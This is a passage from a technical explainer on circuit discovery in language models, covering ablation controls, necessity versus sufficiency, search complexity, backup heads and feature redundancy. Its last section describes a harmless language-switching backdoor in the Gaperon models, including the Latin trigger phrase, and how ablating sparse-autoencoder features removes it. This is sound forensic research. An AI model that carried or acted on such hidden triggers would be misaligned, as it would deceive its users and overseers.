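In the model that Oskin trained, the raw logit and the margin gave opposite results on whether a removal helped or hurt the answer in 3 percent of cases at the median number of components removed, and in 17 percent at the worst. The figures were 39 and 45 percent in GPT-2, and 30 and 40 percent in OLMo-2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. By the raw logit, removing more components also appeared to do less damage at several points in both GPT-2 and OLMo-2, which never happened with the margin. GPT-2's logits may be especially vulnerable because they are so far from zero. The answer's logit was typically about −78, so a 1 percent change in the scale could move it by roughly 0.8, regardless of what happened to the prediction.

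### Controls

Removing enough of any model will damage it, so researchers compare removing the chosen components with removing random sets of the same size. In Oskin's model, removing the 128 highest contributors changed nearly every prediction, while removing 128 random components changed at most 5 percent. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections, and removing the circuit always did more damage than removing any of its random sets. *Circuit Condensation* (2026), which trains models to concentrate a behaviour in fewer connections, reports a median accuracy on the Mary-and-John task of 0.52 after removing the circuit and 0.98 after removing as many random connections.

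Equal size is a weak control if the components differ in kind. One method of finding circuits selected almost only MLP layers in Gemma-2-2B, although these are just 26 of the model's 234 heads and MLP layers. A random set would consist mostly of heads, which do much less work individually. Li and Subramani therefore match their random sets by component type as well as size, and define

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model

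This measures joint necessity, since they remove the whole circuit at once.

Control features also need to match the tested features in activity. Subtracting an inactive feature does nothing, because its strength is zero. Li and Subramani's autoencoders have 16,384 features per layer, of which about 100 are active on a typical token. A random set of 16 features would therefore contain an average of 0.1 active ones, and removing it would have no effect at least nine times out of ten. Almost any set of active features would look important by comparison. A fairer control uses features that are active on the same prompt with similar strength.

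Even strongly active components may do general damage that has little to do with the answer. Oskin measures this with

specificity = drop in the answer's logit / average absolute change in the other logits

Removing the 64 components that contributed most to the answer gave a specificity of 5.5, compared with 2.7 for the 64 most active components. Oskin uses the raw logit here, which usually agrees with the margin in this model, but the measure would be less reliable in GPT-2. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) applies the same idea to features. It divides the change in the target feature by the average change in all the others, so a ratio near 1 indicates general damage.

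Specificity can also mean that a circuit matters more for its own task than for others. Li and Subramani tested circuits for six tasks, including addition and science questions, in five models. With one search method, removing a task's own circuit of heads and MLP layers lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. With a different method, the gap was 5.4 points. Removing most of these circuits had done more damage than removing matched random sets, so a circuit can pass that control even if it consists largely of parts the model needs for other tasks too. The gaps were much larger for circuits of individual neurons, at 29.4 and 26.8 points.

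### How much do these choices matter?

Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies of circuits and found that no two had used the same method. The studies differed in the size of the components, the replacement value and the token positions. They also differed in whether they removed components or connections, used noising or denoising, and removed the circuit or everything else.

These details had a large effect on the Mary-and-John circuit's score. The original test replaced whole heads outside the circuit with their averages, and the circuit recovered 87 percent of the model's logit difference. When Miller and colleagues replaced individual connections instead, the median score was well over 100 percent, meaning that the isolated circuit gave the right name a larger lead over the wrong one than the full model did. Scores were lower with resampled values than with averages, and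 lower when every token position was ablated than when only some were. The score also rose with the number of prompts used to compute the averages, and it varied so much between prompts that many individual results were poor even when the average was good.

Later work suggests that the replacement value matters most when researchers keep a circuit and replace everything else. Oskin found that replacing the identified components with zeros changed 81 percent of predictions, compared with 74 percent for means and 75 percent for resampled values. Keeping only those components and replacing the rest with zeros preserved 33 percent of predictions, compared with 5 percent for means and 3 percent for resampled values. Oskin argues that zeroing everything else overstates the circuit's performance because it also removes the many components that suppress the answer.

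Other removal methods give similar results. Li and Subramani repeated their experiments with mean ablation, and the drops in accuracy correlated with those from zero ablation at 0.97 for circuits of heads and MLP layers, and at 0.80 or higher for neurons. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies models that learn from examples in the prompt to add one to every sum. Removing the relevant heads always restored ordinary addition, whether they were replaced with zeros, means or values matched to each prompt.

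*Circuit Condensation* offers a likely explanation, that the choice of replacement values matters more when a test replaces more of the model. The researchers found their circuits using values from altered prompts. When they switched to means, some circuits scored 0.00, though a similar circuit in another model still scored 0.92. Circuits that still scored well under other replacement values generally kept most of the model.

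The agreement among removal tests may not extend to components with weak effects. Oskin removed the largest contributors, whose loss is easy to detect with any replacement value, whereas Li and Janson's rankings covered every head and MLP layer and differed a good deal. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tried to find the backup heads in the Mary-and-John circuit by removing heads one at a time. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this method scored 0.603 with zeros as replacements and 0.753 with means. A method that accounts for other removals scored at least 0.941 with every replacement value tested.

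*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) proposes a stricter standard that does not rely on a single replacement value. A component counts as unimportant for a prediction only if researchers can remove it, partly or completely, together with any combination of other unimportant components, without changing the output. There are too many combinations to test them all, so the researchers sample them at random.

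## How are necessary and sufficient sets found?

A model with n components has 2^n possible sets of components to remove. GPT-2 small has about 10^47 such sets if each attention head and MLP layer counts as one component. If each neuron and attention channel counts separately, it has 46,080 components, which form 16 trillion sets of three. Testing a set takes at least one run of the model, so researchers can test only a tiny share of them. The set they report therefore depends on how they search as well as on the model.

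### Is there a shortcut?

A problem can have too many candidates to check and still be easy to solve. A list of 100 names has more possible orders than there are atoms in the observable universe, yet a computer can alphabetise it instantly without checking them all. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) show in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* that circuit searches almost certainly have no similar shortcut for most of the questions researchers care about.

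Given a multilayer perceptron, one input and a number u, we can ask whether some set of at most u neurons is enough to reproduce the output, and whether removing some set of at most u neurons would change it. Adolfi and colleagues prove that both problems are NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm always solves them in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network. Both problems remain hard when the network is shallow. Approximating the smallest set is also hard. Unless some widely held conjectures are false, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a set within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or within an arbitrarily small percentage of it.

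Finding a small circuit that works on every possible input is even harder. It is easier to check whether a prediction stays the same after removing any k members of a small, pre-selected group. A group of 20 components has only about a million subsets, however large the rest of the model is.

These are worst-case results for multilayer perceptrons. They are relevant to language models because transformers contain such perceptrons, but a particular trained model may have structure that makes the search easy. Adolfi and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, although they think the evidence so far is against it. They also note that researchers can translate the NP-complete problems into logical formulas and use existing solvers, which often work well in practice.

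### Four grades of "minimal"

One version of the problem, finding a quasi-minimal circuit, is easy. Such a circuit is a sufficient set with at least one known member whose removal breaks it, though the other members may be surplus. The search starts with all the components in any order and removes them from the front. The prediction holds with every component present and fails with all of them removed, so at some point removing one more must break it. Binary search finds such a point in about 16 tests for 46,080 components.

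ACDC, a popular automated search method from 2023, goes through a network and removes each component that affects the output only slightly. Adolfi and colleagues argue that it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits but unlikely to find truly minimal ones. They think this helps explain why published circuits often contain surplus components and vary with the search settings.

Hadad and colleagues define three stronger grades of minimality. A circuit is locally minimal if removing any one member breaks it, subset-minimal if removing any group of members breaks it, and cardinally minimal if the model contains no smaller sufficient set. A greedy search tries removing each of the n components in turn and leaves it out if the prediction stays the same. Repeating this pass until no more components can be removed takes up to n² tests and guarantees only local minimality. If adding components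 never breaks a sufficient set (the monotonicity assumption), a single pass of n tests guarantees subset-minimality.

Even then, the result depends on the order in which features are removed. In the earlier example, five features push by 3, 2, 1, 1 and 1, and a set is sufficient if its total exceeds 2.5. A greedy search that tries to remove the largest features first drops the 3 and the 2, then has to keep all three 1s. A search that starts with the smallest drops everything except the 3. Both sets are subset-minimal, but the first has three features and the second has one.

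Hadad and colleagues also combine greedy search with neural network verifiers, programs that prove a property holds for every input in a region instead of testing a sample. On a model that classifies handwritten digits, ordinary searches took a third of a second per circuit, but only 19 percent of their circuits matched the model throughout the region. All the verified circuits matched it and were only slightly larger, but each took about ten minutes to find. The researchers also listed small sets whose removal breaks the prediction and used them to calculate a lower bound on circuit size, which some of their circuits met exactly. All these tests used small image models, and current verifiers can't handle large language models.

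### Stable circuits

Other methods guarantee that a circuit is stable, but not that it is minimal. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz et al., 2026) runs a search on many random subsets of the example prompts and keeps the components that the search selects consistently. With high statistical confidence, a limited number of changes to the examples would not affect whether each component is included. On language tasks in GPT-2 small, the resulting circuits used up to 80 percent fewer connections than ordinary ones, with equal or better accuracy.

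*CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) varies the thresholds for pruning an attribution graph and keeps only the connections that survive every setting. In the main tests, the average Jaccard overlap between two pruned graphs (the number of members they share divided by the number that appear in either) was 0.33 on Gemma-2-2B and 0.35 on Llama-3.2-1B. Some of the disagreement is deliberate, since Parekh chose settings that prune different parts of the graph.

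Redundancy is a problem for both approaches. If a search picks one of two interchangeable components on half its runs and the other on the rest, neither is stable, and both may be discarded even though the prediction needs one of them.

### Single removals and gradients

Leave-one-out testing removes each component alone, which takes one run per component plus one for the intact model. Attribution patching is a faster approximation. It estimates the effect of replacing a component's activation as

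estimated effect = (replacement − original activation) × gradient

where the gradient is the rate at which the output measure changes with that activation. One backward pass through the model gives the gradient for every component, so a few passes can replace thousands of ablations. EAP-IG, short for edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, scores the connections between components instead. It averages the gradient over several points between the original and altered inputs, then keeps the highest-scoring connections.

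A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, but an ablation is usually a large change. In Mueller's example, either of two neurons can drive a third close to its maximum. A slight change to either one then has almost no effect, so attribution patching gives both a score near zero. Averaging gradients over intermediate points helps, because some of those points may fall where the third neuron has not yet levelled off.

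Backups that do nothing until another component fails are harder to find. *Conditional Co-Ablation* proves that such a backup can have exactly the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect as an irrelevant component, in which case no score based on these quantities can distinguish them. When used to find the eight backup heads in the Mary-and-John circuit, attribution patching ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 65 percent of the time and EAP-IG 58 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

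Statistical tests of minimality can also go wrong. A researcher might add random connections to a circuit and test whether removing a real member does more damage than removing an added connection. If two members are interchangeable, removing either one alone would do little damage, so both would look unnecessary, even though removing both would break the circuit.

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues treat circuit discovery as an optimisation problem in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* because they consider earlier searches either inefficient or inaccurate. Better optimisation may still miss backups, because the smallest circuit that reproduces the output includes only one of two interchangeable parts.

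### Removing the known circuit and testing again

*Conditional Co-Ablation* measures each remaining component's effect twice:

growth = effect of removing it after the known set is gone − effect of removing it from the intact model

For the Mary-and-John circuit, the known set is the three name mover heads, which leaves 141 candidate heads. Testing each candidate takes two runs, plus two comparison runs shared by all candidates. The method measures the effect as the overall change in the output distribution, so it doesn't require the right answer.

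Backups ranked above other heads 94 percent of the time. Ranking heads by their effect after the removal, without subtracting their original effect, lowered this to 76 percent, because heads that were already important also scored highly. The result also depended on which heads were removed. When the researchers removed other sets of three heads at similar depths, whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to 40 percent, slightly worse than guessing.

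They then added the top eight heads to the incomplete circuit and checked whether removing the name movers affected it as it affects the full model. The gap between the two effects fell from 0.47 logits to 0.24, whereas with eight random heads it was 0.50. Ranking heads only by their effect after removal reduced the gap further, to 0.18, even though that ranking was worse at identifying the known backups. A smaller gap therefore doesn't prove that a search has found the right heads.

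The evidence from other circuits is weaker. In twelve tests covering four mechanisms, the rankings had an average correlation of only 0.12 with a separate measure of how much each head compensates. In eight other models, the selected heads always completed the circuit better than random heads, but they outperformed the model's next-strongest heads of the same type in only five of the eight models.

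The method also needs a known set to start from. Removing components one at a time can't supply that set when redundant components act simultaneously, which Mueller considers the hardest case.

Removing a circuit doesn't always expose another. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) studied how models represent whether something is alive. After removing the smallest circuit that reached a faithfulness of 0.85, the researchers ran EAP-IG again on what remained. In all four models, the best circuit it found had a faithfulness near zero. This is evidence against a second compact circuit, but a backup could still exist if it is spread over many connections or if EAP-IG is bad at finding it.

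### Requiring many combinations to work

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* uses a search that also determines what the components are. The researchers split the weight matrices of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into simple pieces. They trained the pieces so that only a few matter for any one prediction and the rest can be removed in any combination. Random sampling could easily miss the most harmful combinations, so they also searched for removals that do as much damage as possible.

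The training goal is for every set that contains the important pieces to be sufficient. A form of monotonicity is therefore trained for rather than assumed, though training can achieve it only approximately. The goal also means that two interchangeable pieces can't both count as unimportant, because removing both would change the output. One of them still can, so the important pieces form a robust sufficient set that may leave out some pieces the prediction could use.

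### How a count goes from 53 to 23,971

Oskin's study reports several counts for the same model, because the result depends on the procedure. Its main results cover 115 predictions to which the model gave a probability of at least 0.3.

The carrying set consists of the top contributors that together supply 90 percent of the total push toward the predicted token. Some contributions are negative, so this total could be the net sum, the sum of the positive contributions, or the sum of the absolute values of all contributions.

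In a toy model, three components contribute 5, 3 and 2 logits, another 1,000 contribute 0.05 each, and a further 1,000 contribute −0.05 each. The small contributions cancel, leaving a total of 10 logits. The table compares this model with the medians Oskin reports.

| Total used | Toy total | Components for 90%, toy model | Components for 90%, Oskin's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net sum | 10 | 3 | 53 |
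| Positive terms only | 60 | 883 | 11,974 |
| Absolute values | 110 | 1,783 | 23,971 |

The choice of total changes the count by a factor of 452 in the real model. Changing the 90 percent threshold has a much smaller effect. In five of the models Oskin trained, lowering the threshold to 80 percent reduced the count by about a fifth, and raising it to 99 percent increased the count by about a fifth. Treating each attention head as one component, instead of 64 channels, reduces the count from 53 to 24.

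Oskin prefers the net sum because it is what the components together add to the logit. But the negative terms in this model typically add up to 20 times the net, so the positive terms must add up to 21 times the net. The carrying set therefore supplies only about 4 percent of the positive total. We can't tell from the arithmetic whether the negative terms cancel the other 96 percent or these 53 components. Justifying the smaller count requires ablations and evidence about what the negative terms do.

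### What is the opposing push for?

The negative terms may form a circuit that suppresses particular answers. To test this, Oskin looked for pairs of positions in text that shared their last four tokens but led to different confident predictions, so that the answer at one position was a plausible alternative at the other. There were a hundred such pairs for each of six models.

The losing token's net push was still positive in at least 95 percent of pairs. It lost because the winner's push was larger, typically by three to five logits. Removing eight of the winner's strongest supporters changed the prediction in 30 to 72 percent of pairs, depending on the model. Removing eight of the loser's strongest suppressors made the loser win in only 8 to 26 percent. Oskin adds that the loser was suppressed no differently from any other token.

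Oskin concludes that most of the opposing push is a by-product of moving information between layers and keeping it organised. In support of this, a fixed linear function of a layer's input accounts for 74 percent of what the layer adds to the residual stream, whatever the model is about to predict. Targeted suppression can still occur on particular tasks. GPT-2 was one of the six models, and GPT-2 small's negative name mover heads lower the score of the name they attend to.

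### Removing components until the answer changes

Oskin's required set is the shortest run of top contributors whose removal changes the predicted token. Such a set exists for 73 percent of predictions, and its median size among those is 13 components. For the rest, the predicted token stayed the same after every removal, even when the whole carrying set was removed. When Oskin removed the same number of components from every prediction, half of the predictions changed only once that number reached 32.

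Oskin had to test every length in turn because removing more components doesn't always push the result in the same direction. In the models trained for the study, when removing a shorter run of components had changed the answer, removing more restored the original in 11 to 28 percent of cases. One possible reason is that a component supports the original answer but supports its rival even more. Because monotonicity fails fairly often, guarantees that depend on it may not hold for these models.

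The ranking also counts only a component's direct contribution to the token. A head that affects the prediction only by changing what a later head does gets no credit, however much the prediction depends on it. Late layers get too much credit as a result. In this model, the later half received about twice as much direct credit as the earlier half, but removing its top 16 components changed only 32 percent of predictions, while removing the earlier half's top 16 changed 29 percent.

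### Building a sufficient set

The search for a sufficient set runs in the opposite direction. It keeps a small set of components at the position where the model makes its prediction, replaces all the others there with zeros, and checks whether the same token still comes out on top. It has three steps:

1. Start with the required set, or with the carrying set if no required set exists.
2. If the answer is wrong, find the member whose contribution has fallen furthest below its normal level. Restore the components that normally supply its input, and repeat until the answer returns.
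3. Test the removal of each member, drop the largest group of least important members that the prediction can spare, and repeat until no single member can go.

The result is locally minimal in Hadad and colleagues' sense. Without monotonicity, it may still contain a smaller sufficient set.

Oskin tried this on 150 predictions, but excluded the 12 percent in which the token embedding alone gave the right answer, because they couldn't be used to study the components. The search succeeded on 115 of the others, with a median of 8 components. Eight random components never reproduced the answer, and the eight highest contributors did so only 7 percent of the time, so large contributions alone don't make a set sufficient. A large number of components doesn't guarantee sufficiency either, since the failed searches had restored an average of 489 without recovering the answer.

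The sets also depend on context. When Oskin kept the same components in a different text with a different answer, the original token appeared only 7 percent of the time. The results don't seem to depend on replacing everything else with zeros. A simpler search found a median of 16 components when it used zeros and 18 when it used the linear function described above to supply the missing output.

Oskin also traced the carrying set's inputs back through the layers and found a much larger set of 736 components, or 1.6 percent of the model. Removing this set changed 98 percent of predictions, compared with 9 percent for random sets of the same size.

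### How can 8 be enough if 13 must go?

As the five-feature example showed, a prediction survives as long as one working set remains, so changing it requires disabling all of them. The two tests also differ in how much support for other tokens they leave. Removing 13 components leaves the rest of the model in place, including whatever supports other tokens. Keeping only 8 removes most of that support too, so the original token can remain the top prediction with less support of its own.

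A necessary set can also be smaller than a sufficient one. In one of Oskin's examples, the model predicts "have" after "When everything is going well then you just". The simpler search found a sufficient set of 18 components, but removing a single attention channel in layer 1 from the intact model changes the answer. This is an AND arrangement, in which the channel feeds a neuron in layer 10, which feeds the neuron in layer 11 that promotes "have" most strongly.

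Both medians are upper bounds on the size of the smallest possible sets, because the searches may have missed flip sets of fewer than 13 components and sufficient sets of fewer than 8. The medians also cover different selections of predictions. For both reasons, they don't show that the smallest sufficient set is usually smaller than the smallest flip set.

### More than one sufficient set

Oskin repeated the search from a random starting set of the same size. This search succeeded on 85 percent of predictions, compared with 89 percent from the usual starting point, and the median size of the sets found was six for both. But the two searches often found different sets. Their Jaccard overlap was 0.31, compared with 0.0004 expected by chance. About half the pairs of sets shared at least half their members, and a fifth shared none.

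When two sufficient sets share no members and monotonicity holds, no single component is necessary. A published sufficient set may therefore correctly describe one way the model can produce an answer, but not the only way. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* similarly notes that models can run several imperfect copies of a mechanism in parallel, so a recovered circuit may not identify a unique mechanism.

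### Twelve other models

Oskin applied the same procedures to twelve models trained by other organisations, with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters. These are the medians for six of them:

| Model | Carrying set, net sum | Same count, absolute values | Top contributors removed when the median prediction changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124M | 81 | 21,390 | 16 |
| OPT, 125M | 31 | 3,291 | 8 |
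| Gemma-3, 1B | 208 | 66,695 | 32 |
| Llama-3.2, 3B | 162 | 122,212 | 16 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 191 | 210,394 | 32 |
| Mistral, 7B | 330 | 194,783 | 64 |

Larger models tend to have larger carrying sets, but the sets grow more slowly than the models. They contain about 0.2 percent of the components in GPT-2 and a few hundredths of a percent in the largest models. Llama-3.2 3B has a smaller carrying set than Gemma-3 1B, so size isn't the only influence. Oskin also finds that carrying sets shrink as confidence rises, so counts from different studies are comparable only if the predictions have similar confidence.

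The sufficient sets ranged from 2 to 16 components across the twelve models, with the largest models toward the lower end. A model can therefore have a large carrying set and a small sufficient set. The search is less reliable in larger models. It took a few dozen runs per prediction in twelve-layer models, but for some predictions in a 24-layer model it reached a limit ten times higher and found only a loose upper bound.

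## What happens when features are removed one at a time and then together?

A fair comparison of single and joint ablation uses the same components, the same prompts and the same measure of damage for both. Few experiments on language models meet all three conditions. Many focus on joint removal, and an experiment that includes both can still spread the removed features across prompts with different answers. The size of a joint effect therefore needs careful interpretation before it counts as evidence about redundancy.

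### Fifteen name features that GPT-2 can spare

In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder with 1,024 features on GPT-2 small's residual stream at layer 9, at the last token of prompts from the Mary-and-John task. The prompts used 16 names, and every name had at least one feature that was strongly active when that name was the right answer and nearly inactive when it was the repeated name. Activity alone suggests labels for these features such as "the answer is Mary" and "the answer is Tom".

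Munigety removed each of the ten most selective features alone. On prompts where the feature's own name was the answer, the right name's lead over the other name fell by 0.67 logits on average. Other prompts hardly changed. Removing several features at once gave these results over all the test prompts:

| Features removed | Average lead of the right name, in logits | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
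| 0 | 3.71 | 100% |
| 1 | 3.60 | 98.4% |
| 5 | 3.47 | 98.4% |
| 10 | 3.32 | 98.4% |
| 15 | 3.33 | 98.4% |

Munigety concludes that the features are "collectively not necessary" and that the network has redundant pathways for the task. The first conclusion is right for this set of features, but the second doesn't follow, because the ten most selective features belong to ten different names. For any given prompt, removing all ten is therefore close to removing one. If the answer is "Mary", for example, only one of the removed features favours "Mary", and the other nine favour other names.

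The numbers fit this reading. If removing each of the ten features lowers the lead by 0.67 logits on prompts with its own name and has no effect on other prompts, and the 16 names are equally common, then removing all ten should lower the average lead by 10 × 0.67 / 16, or 0.42 logits. The measured drop was 0.39. Separate effects are therefore enough to explain the result, without assuming that other components compensated.

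The correct name's lead was also large compared with what any one feature supplied. If each feature supplied 0.67 logits and their effects added up, removing six features that favour the correct name would put the wrong name ahead on a typical prompt, but removing fewer would not. The experiment therefore shows only that the chosen set was not jointly necessary, and other sets may be. In the same model and on the same task, Wang and colleagues reversed the average preference by removing eleven MLP layers together.

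Removing the fifteen features also leaves much of the activation in place, since they account for 31 percent of its variance, compared with 99.7 percent for the whole dictionary. And Munigety chose them for their selectivity, which was a poor predictor of their effect. The features for "Sid" and "Eve" were the most selective of the ten, at 321 to 1 and 165 to 1, but had the smallest effects (0.34 and 0.30 logits). The feature for "Jane" had the largest effect, 1.16 logits, with a selectivity of only 19 to 1. The correlation between selectivity and effect across the ten features was −0.56. Ten features are too few to establish a general rule, but removing a set chosen by effect might well have done more damage.

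A feature's importance can also depend on the prompt's wording. Munigety rephrased the prompts to read like "it was John who handed a drink to". The ten features stayed strongly active, but in this round of measurements the average effect of removing one fell from 0.89 to 0.42 logits.

### Features that every prompt shares

A similar problem affects sets of features chosen because they recur across prompts. Li and Subramani ranked the features of Gemma-2-2B by importance on each prompt of the Mary-and-John type, then collected the 256 that ranked in the top 10 percent on at least half the prompts. Removing all 256 left accuracy at 100 percent.

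When Li and Subramani instead removed each prompt's own top 10 percent of features, the log-probability of the correct name fell by 12 to 20 nats, a drop in probability by a factor of at least 160,000. They conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that pick out the name differ from prompt to prompt. A list of only the shared features will therefore leave out the ones that supply the answer.

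However, the two removals differ in size. Between 10,700 and 31,100 features received a score on each prompt, so the top 10 percent contains roughly 1,100 to 3,100 features, several times more than 256. Some of the extra damage may come from removing more of the model. Removing the same number of randomly chosen features that are active on the same prompt would help show how much.

### Nine features whose joint removal destroys a skill

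Hoang and colleagues studied tasks in which the prompt sets the rule. In one task, each label belongs to a pair of trigger words. For example, "produce" and "smell" together might stand for "find", and the model has to spot the pair in a string of unrelated words and answer with the label. The researchers looked for features of Gemma-2-2B that are active at the last token regardless of the particular words, without considering the features' effect on the answer. A feature had to be active on at least 90 percent of all examples, and on at least 90 percent of the queries in at least 90 percent of the prompt families.

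In one autoencoder, nine of about 65,000 features qualified for the trigger-word task. Removing all nine together at the last token cut accuracy from 100 percent to 18.4 percent. Accuracy started at 100 percent because the test included only prompts that the intact model answers correctly. As a control, Hoang and colleagues removed 20 other sets of nine features, matched for how often and how strongly they were active, and accuracy averaged 93.6 percent. They kept the autoencoder's reconstruction error in place, which if anything should have made the drop in accuracy smaller.

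They repeated the test for four tasks and three types of autoencoder, which differ in how they keep the number of active features low. The table gives the number of features removed and the accuracy that remained:

| Task | ReLU | TopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the word that followed an earlier sequence | 5 features, 95.7% | 5 features, 65.1% | 4 features, 64.3% |
| Give the label for a pair of trigger words | 25 features, 76.5% | 9 features, 18.4% | 14 features, 19.9% |
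| Complete a rule about made-up categories | 78 features, 71.3% | 22 features, 47.1% | 20 features, 17.9% |
| Translate a word | 27 features, 89.9% | 14 features, 72.9% | 16 features, 66.0% |

All twelve removals did more damage than their controls, which left between 92.1 and 98.7 percent on average. But the amount of damage depended heavily on the autoencoder, even with the same model, layer and selection rule. On the trigger-word task, removing the 25 features selected from the ReLU autoencoder caused a drop of 23.5 points, while removing the nine selected from the TopK autoencoder caused a drop of 81.6. One possible reason is that the ReLU autoencoder divides the same information among more features, many of them active too rarely to pass the 90 percent rule, or that it contains duplicates.

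The nine features in the TopK set for trigger words probably do more than label those words. Four of them are also among the five features in the TopK set for copying, a Jaccard overlap of 0.40. These four may be general features for following patterns in a prompt.

Hoang and colleagues state that the joint result doesn't mean every selected feature is individually necessary. They removed features one at a time to study the direction in which the logits moved, which doesn't show how many answers changed. For features selected on tasks like these, the direction usually varied from prompt to prompt, as expected if a feature helps copy whichever word the prompt requires. Averaging such a feature's effect on any particular word across prompts would understate its strength. The accuracy figures don't show whether removing one of the nine features alone would cause most of the drop in accuracy,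 or whether the remaining features would compensate.

### Twenty connections out of thousands

The prompts in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* come in pairs that differ by one verb. After "The victim was examined by the", the expected noun is a person, while after "The victim was blinded by the", it is a thing or an event. The researchers used EAP-IG to rank the connections between components, then replaced the values of the highest-ranked connections with their values from the other prompt. On their faithfulness scale, 1 means the model keeps its full preference for the right kind of noun, and 0 means it behaves as if it had received the other verb.

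| Model | Connections in the smallest circuit that reached 0.85 | Faithfulness without the top 20 | Faithfulness without the most damaging other 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1,342 | 0.014 | 0.712 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16,806 | 0.031 | 0.741 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4,992 | 0.056 | 0.696 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 12,017 | 0.015 | 0.583 |

The control is stricter than the usual random set because it uses connections that the method also ranks as important. The last column gives the worst result from nine blocks of consecutive ranks (21 to 40, 41 to 60 and so on up to 200) and 100 random draws from the same range. None of these sets did nearly as much damage as the top 20.

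Reproducing the behaviour takes thousands of connections, yet removing 20 abolishes it. The prompts explain much of this difference. They differ only in the verb, so everything the model does to tell them apart depends on information that enters at the verb. The connection from the token embeddings to the first MLP layer had one of the highest scores, but that layer contributed little directly to the choice between the two kinds of noun. It seems to prepare information that later layers use. Replacing the verb's information near its source disables all the later steps, as in an AND arrangement. So 20 connections can be jointly necessary without containing much of the mechanism.

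The researchers removed connections cumulatively, in order of rank. This shows how many of the top-ranked connections must be removed to destroy the behaviour, but not the effect of removing only the twentieth, for example. A few connections near the verb might account for most of the effect.

They also searched for a backup circuit after removing only these 20 connections. The best circuit among the remaining connections had a faithfulness between 0.016 and 0.056. This adds little to the first result, because the whole network without those 20 connections had already scored between 0.014 and 0.056, and finding a backup circuit would have required part of the network to do better than the whole. All these tests cover only the pairs that a model got right, slightly under half in every model.

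### The same task can have a necessary circuit or an unnecessary one

Li and Subramani tested six tasks in five models, ranking components with two methods, EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP). RelP replaces the gradient with a signal that divides credit for the output among the components, layer by layer. A component belongs to a task's circuit if it ranks in the top 10 percent on at least half of 1,000 prompts. The table gives the circuits' average necessity, which is the share of the original accuracy lost from removing the circuit minus the share lost from removing a matched random set.

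| Components | EAP-IG | RelP |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP layers | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| Individual MLP neurons | 0.49 | 0.50 |

The two methods agree on average for neurons but differ by a factor of five for heads and MLP layers. They also select different circuits for the same task, with an average Jaccard overlap of only 0.23 at the level of heads and MLP layers. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlap more, at 0.56.

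Much of the gap probably comes from the MLP layers. On addition, the EAP-IG circuit in Llama-3.2-3B included all 28 of the model's MLP layers, and the one in Gemma-2-2B consisted of 24 of the model's 26 MLP layers and no attention heads. Removing such a circuit removes nearly all the model's processing outside attention. It also undermines the control, because Li and Subramani draw their matched random set from outside the circuit, and no matching set exists when the circuit includes all or nearly all of the MLP layers. The high score for EAP-IG may therefore reflect how much language models need their MLP layers more than anything about the six tasks.

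How necessary a circuit is also depends on the task. Li and Subramani found low necessity for evaluating logical expressions such as "true and (false or true)", whichever components they removed. The models had little accuracy to lose, since they started at 57 to 88 percent and random guessing would score 50 percent. On the Mary-and-John task, circuits of heads and MLP layers were generally necessary, but removing the neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. The 256 shared features in Gemma-2-2B fit the same pattern.

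Addition was the clearest example of a task needing certain components much more than other tasks did. Li and Subramani took the heads and MLP layers that appeared in the circuit for every addition prompt but not in another task's circuit. Removing them reduced accuracy by 95 percent on addition and by 25 percent on the other tasks. For the other five tasks, removing the components exclusive to a task's circuit harmed other tasks about as much as the task itself, or more.

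Necessity scores also depend heavily on how often neurons must recur across prompts to be included in a circuit. When Li and Subramani raised this threshold from 50 to 85 percent of prompts, the circuits became nearly empty and average necessity fell from about 51 points to between 5 and 19. A low score can therefore mean that the model has alternatives to the removed neurons, or that the rule for building the circuit left out most of the neurons the model needs for each prompt.

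### One feature can carry most of a backdoor

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model learns in training and shows only when a particular trigger appears. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied a harmless backdoor in Gaperon, a family of English-French models. The words "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" make the models continue an English text in French, and a different Latin phrase makes them switch to German.

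Antoun and colleagues trained autoencoders at several layers and ranked the features by how well they distinguish triggered prompts from ordinary ones. They then removed the top ten features, both individually and all together, on the same 100 prompts. The table shows how far the rate of switching fell, in percentage points. Each row comes from the autoencoder with the largest joint effect in its group. "Enriched" means the autoencoder's training text contained extra examples of the triggers.

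| Trigger, model and layer | All ten features | Best single feature |
|---|---|---|
| German, 8B, layer 15, enriched | 92 | 90 |
| German, 8B, layer 26, enriched | 73 | 70 |
| French, 8B, layer 15, enriched | 79 | 67 |
| French, 8B, layer 15 | 38 | 23 |
| German, 1B, layer 12 | 86 | 60 |
| French, 8B, layer 26, enriched | 6 | 17 |

In the first three rows, one feature accounts for at least 85 percent of the joint effect. This limits the redundancy ratio, because the sum of the single effects is at least as large as the largest one, provided that none of the other single removals strengthens the backdoor. The ratio is at most 92 / 90, or 1.02, for German in the first row and at most 1.18 for French at the same layer, so there can be little redundancy among the ten features in those cases. For German in the 1B model the limit is 1.43, so some redundancy is possible.

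In the last row, removing one feature had a larger effect than removing all ten. Monotonicity could fail here because some of the other nine features suppress the switch to French. The difference could also be due to chance, since there were only 100 prompts and the interval around the joint effect runs from −6 to 18 points.

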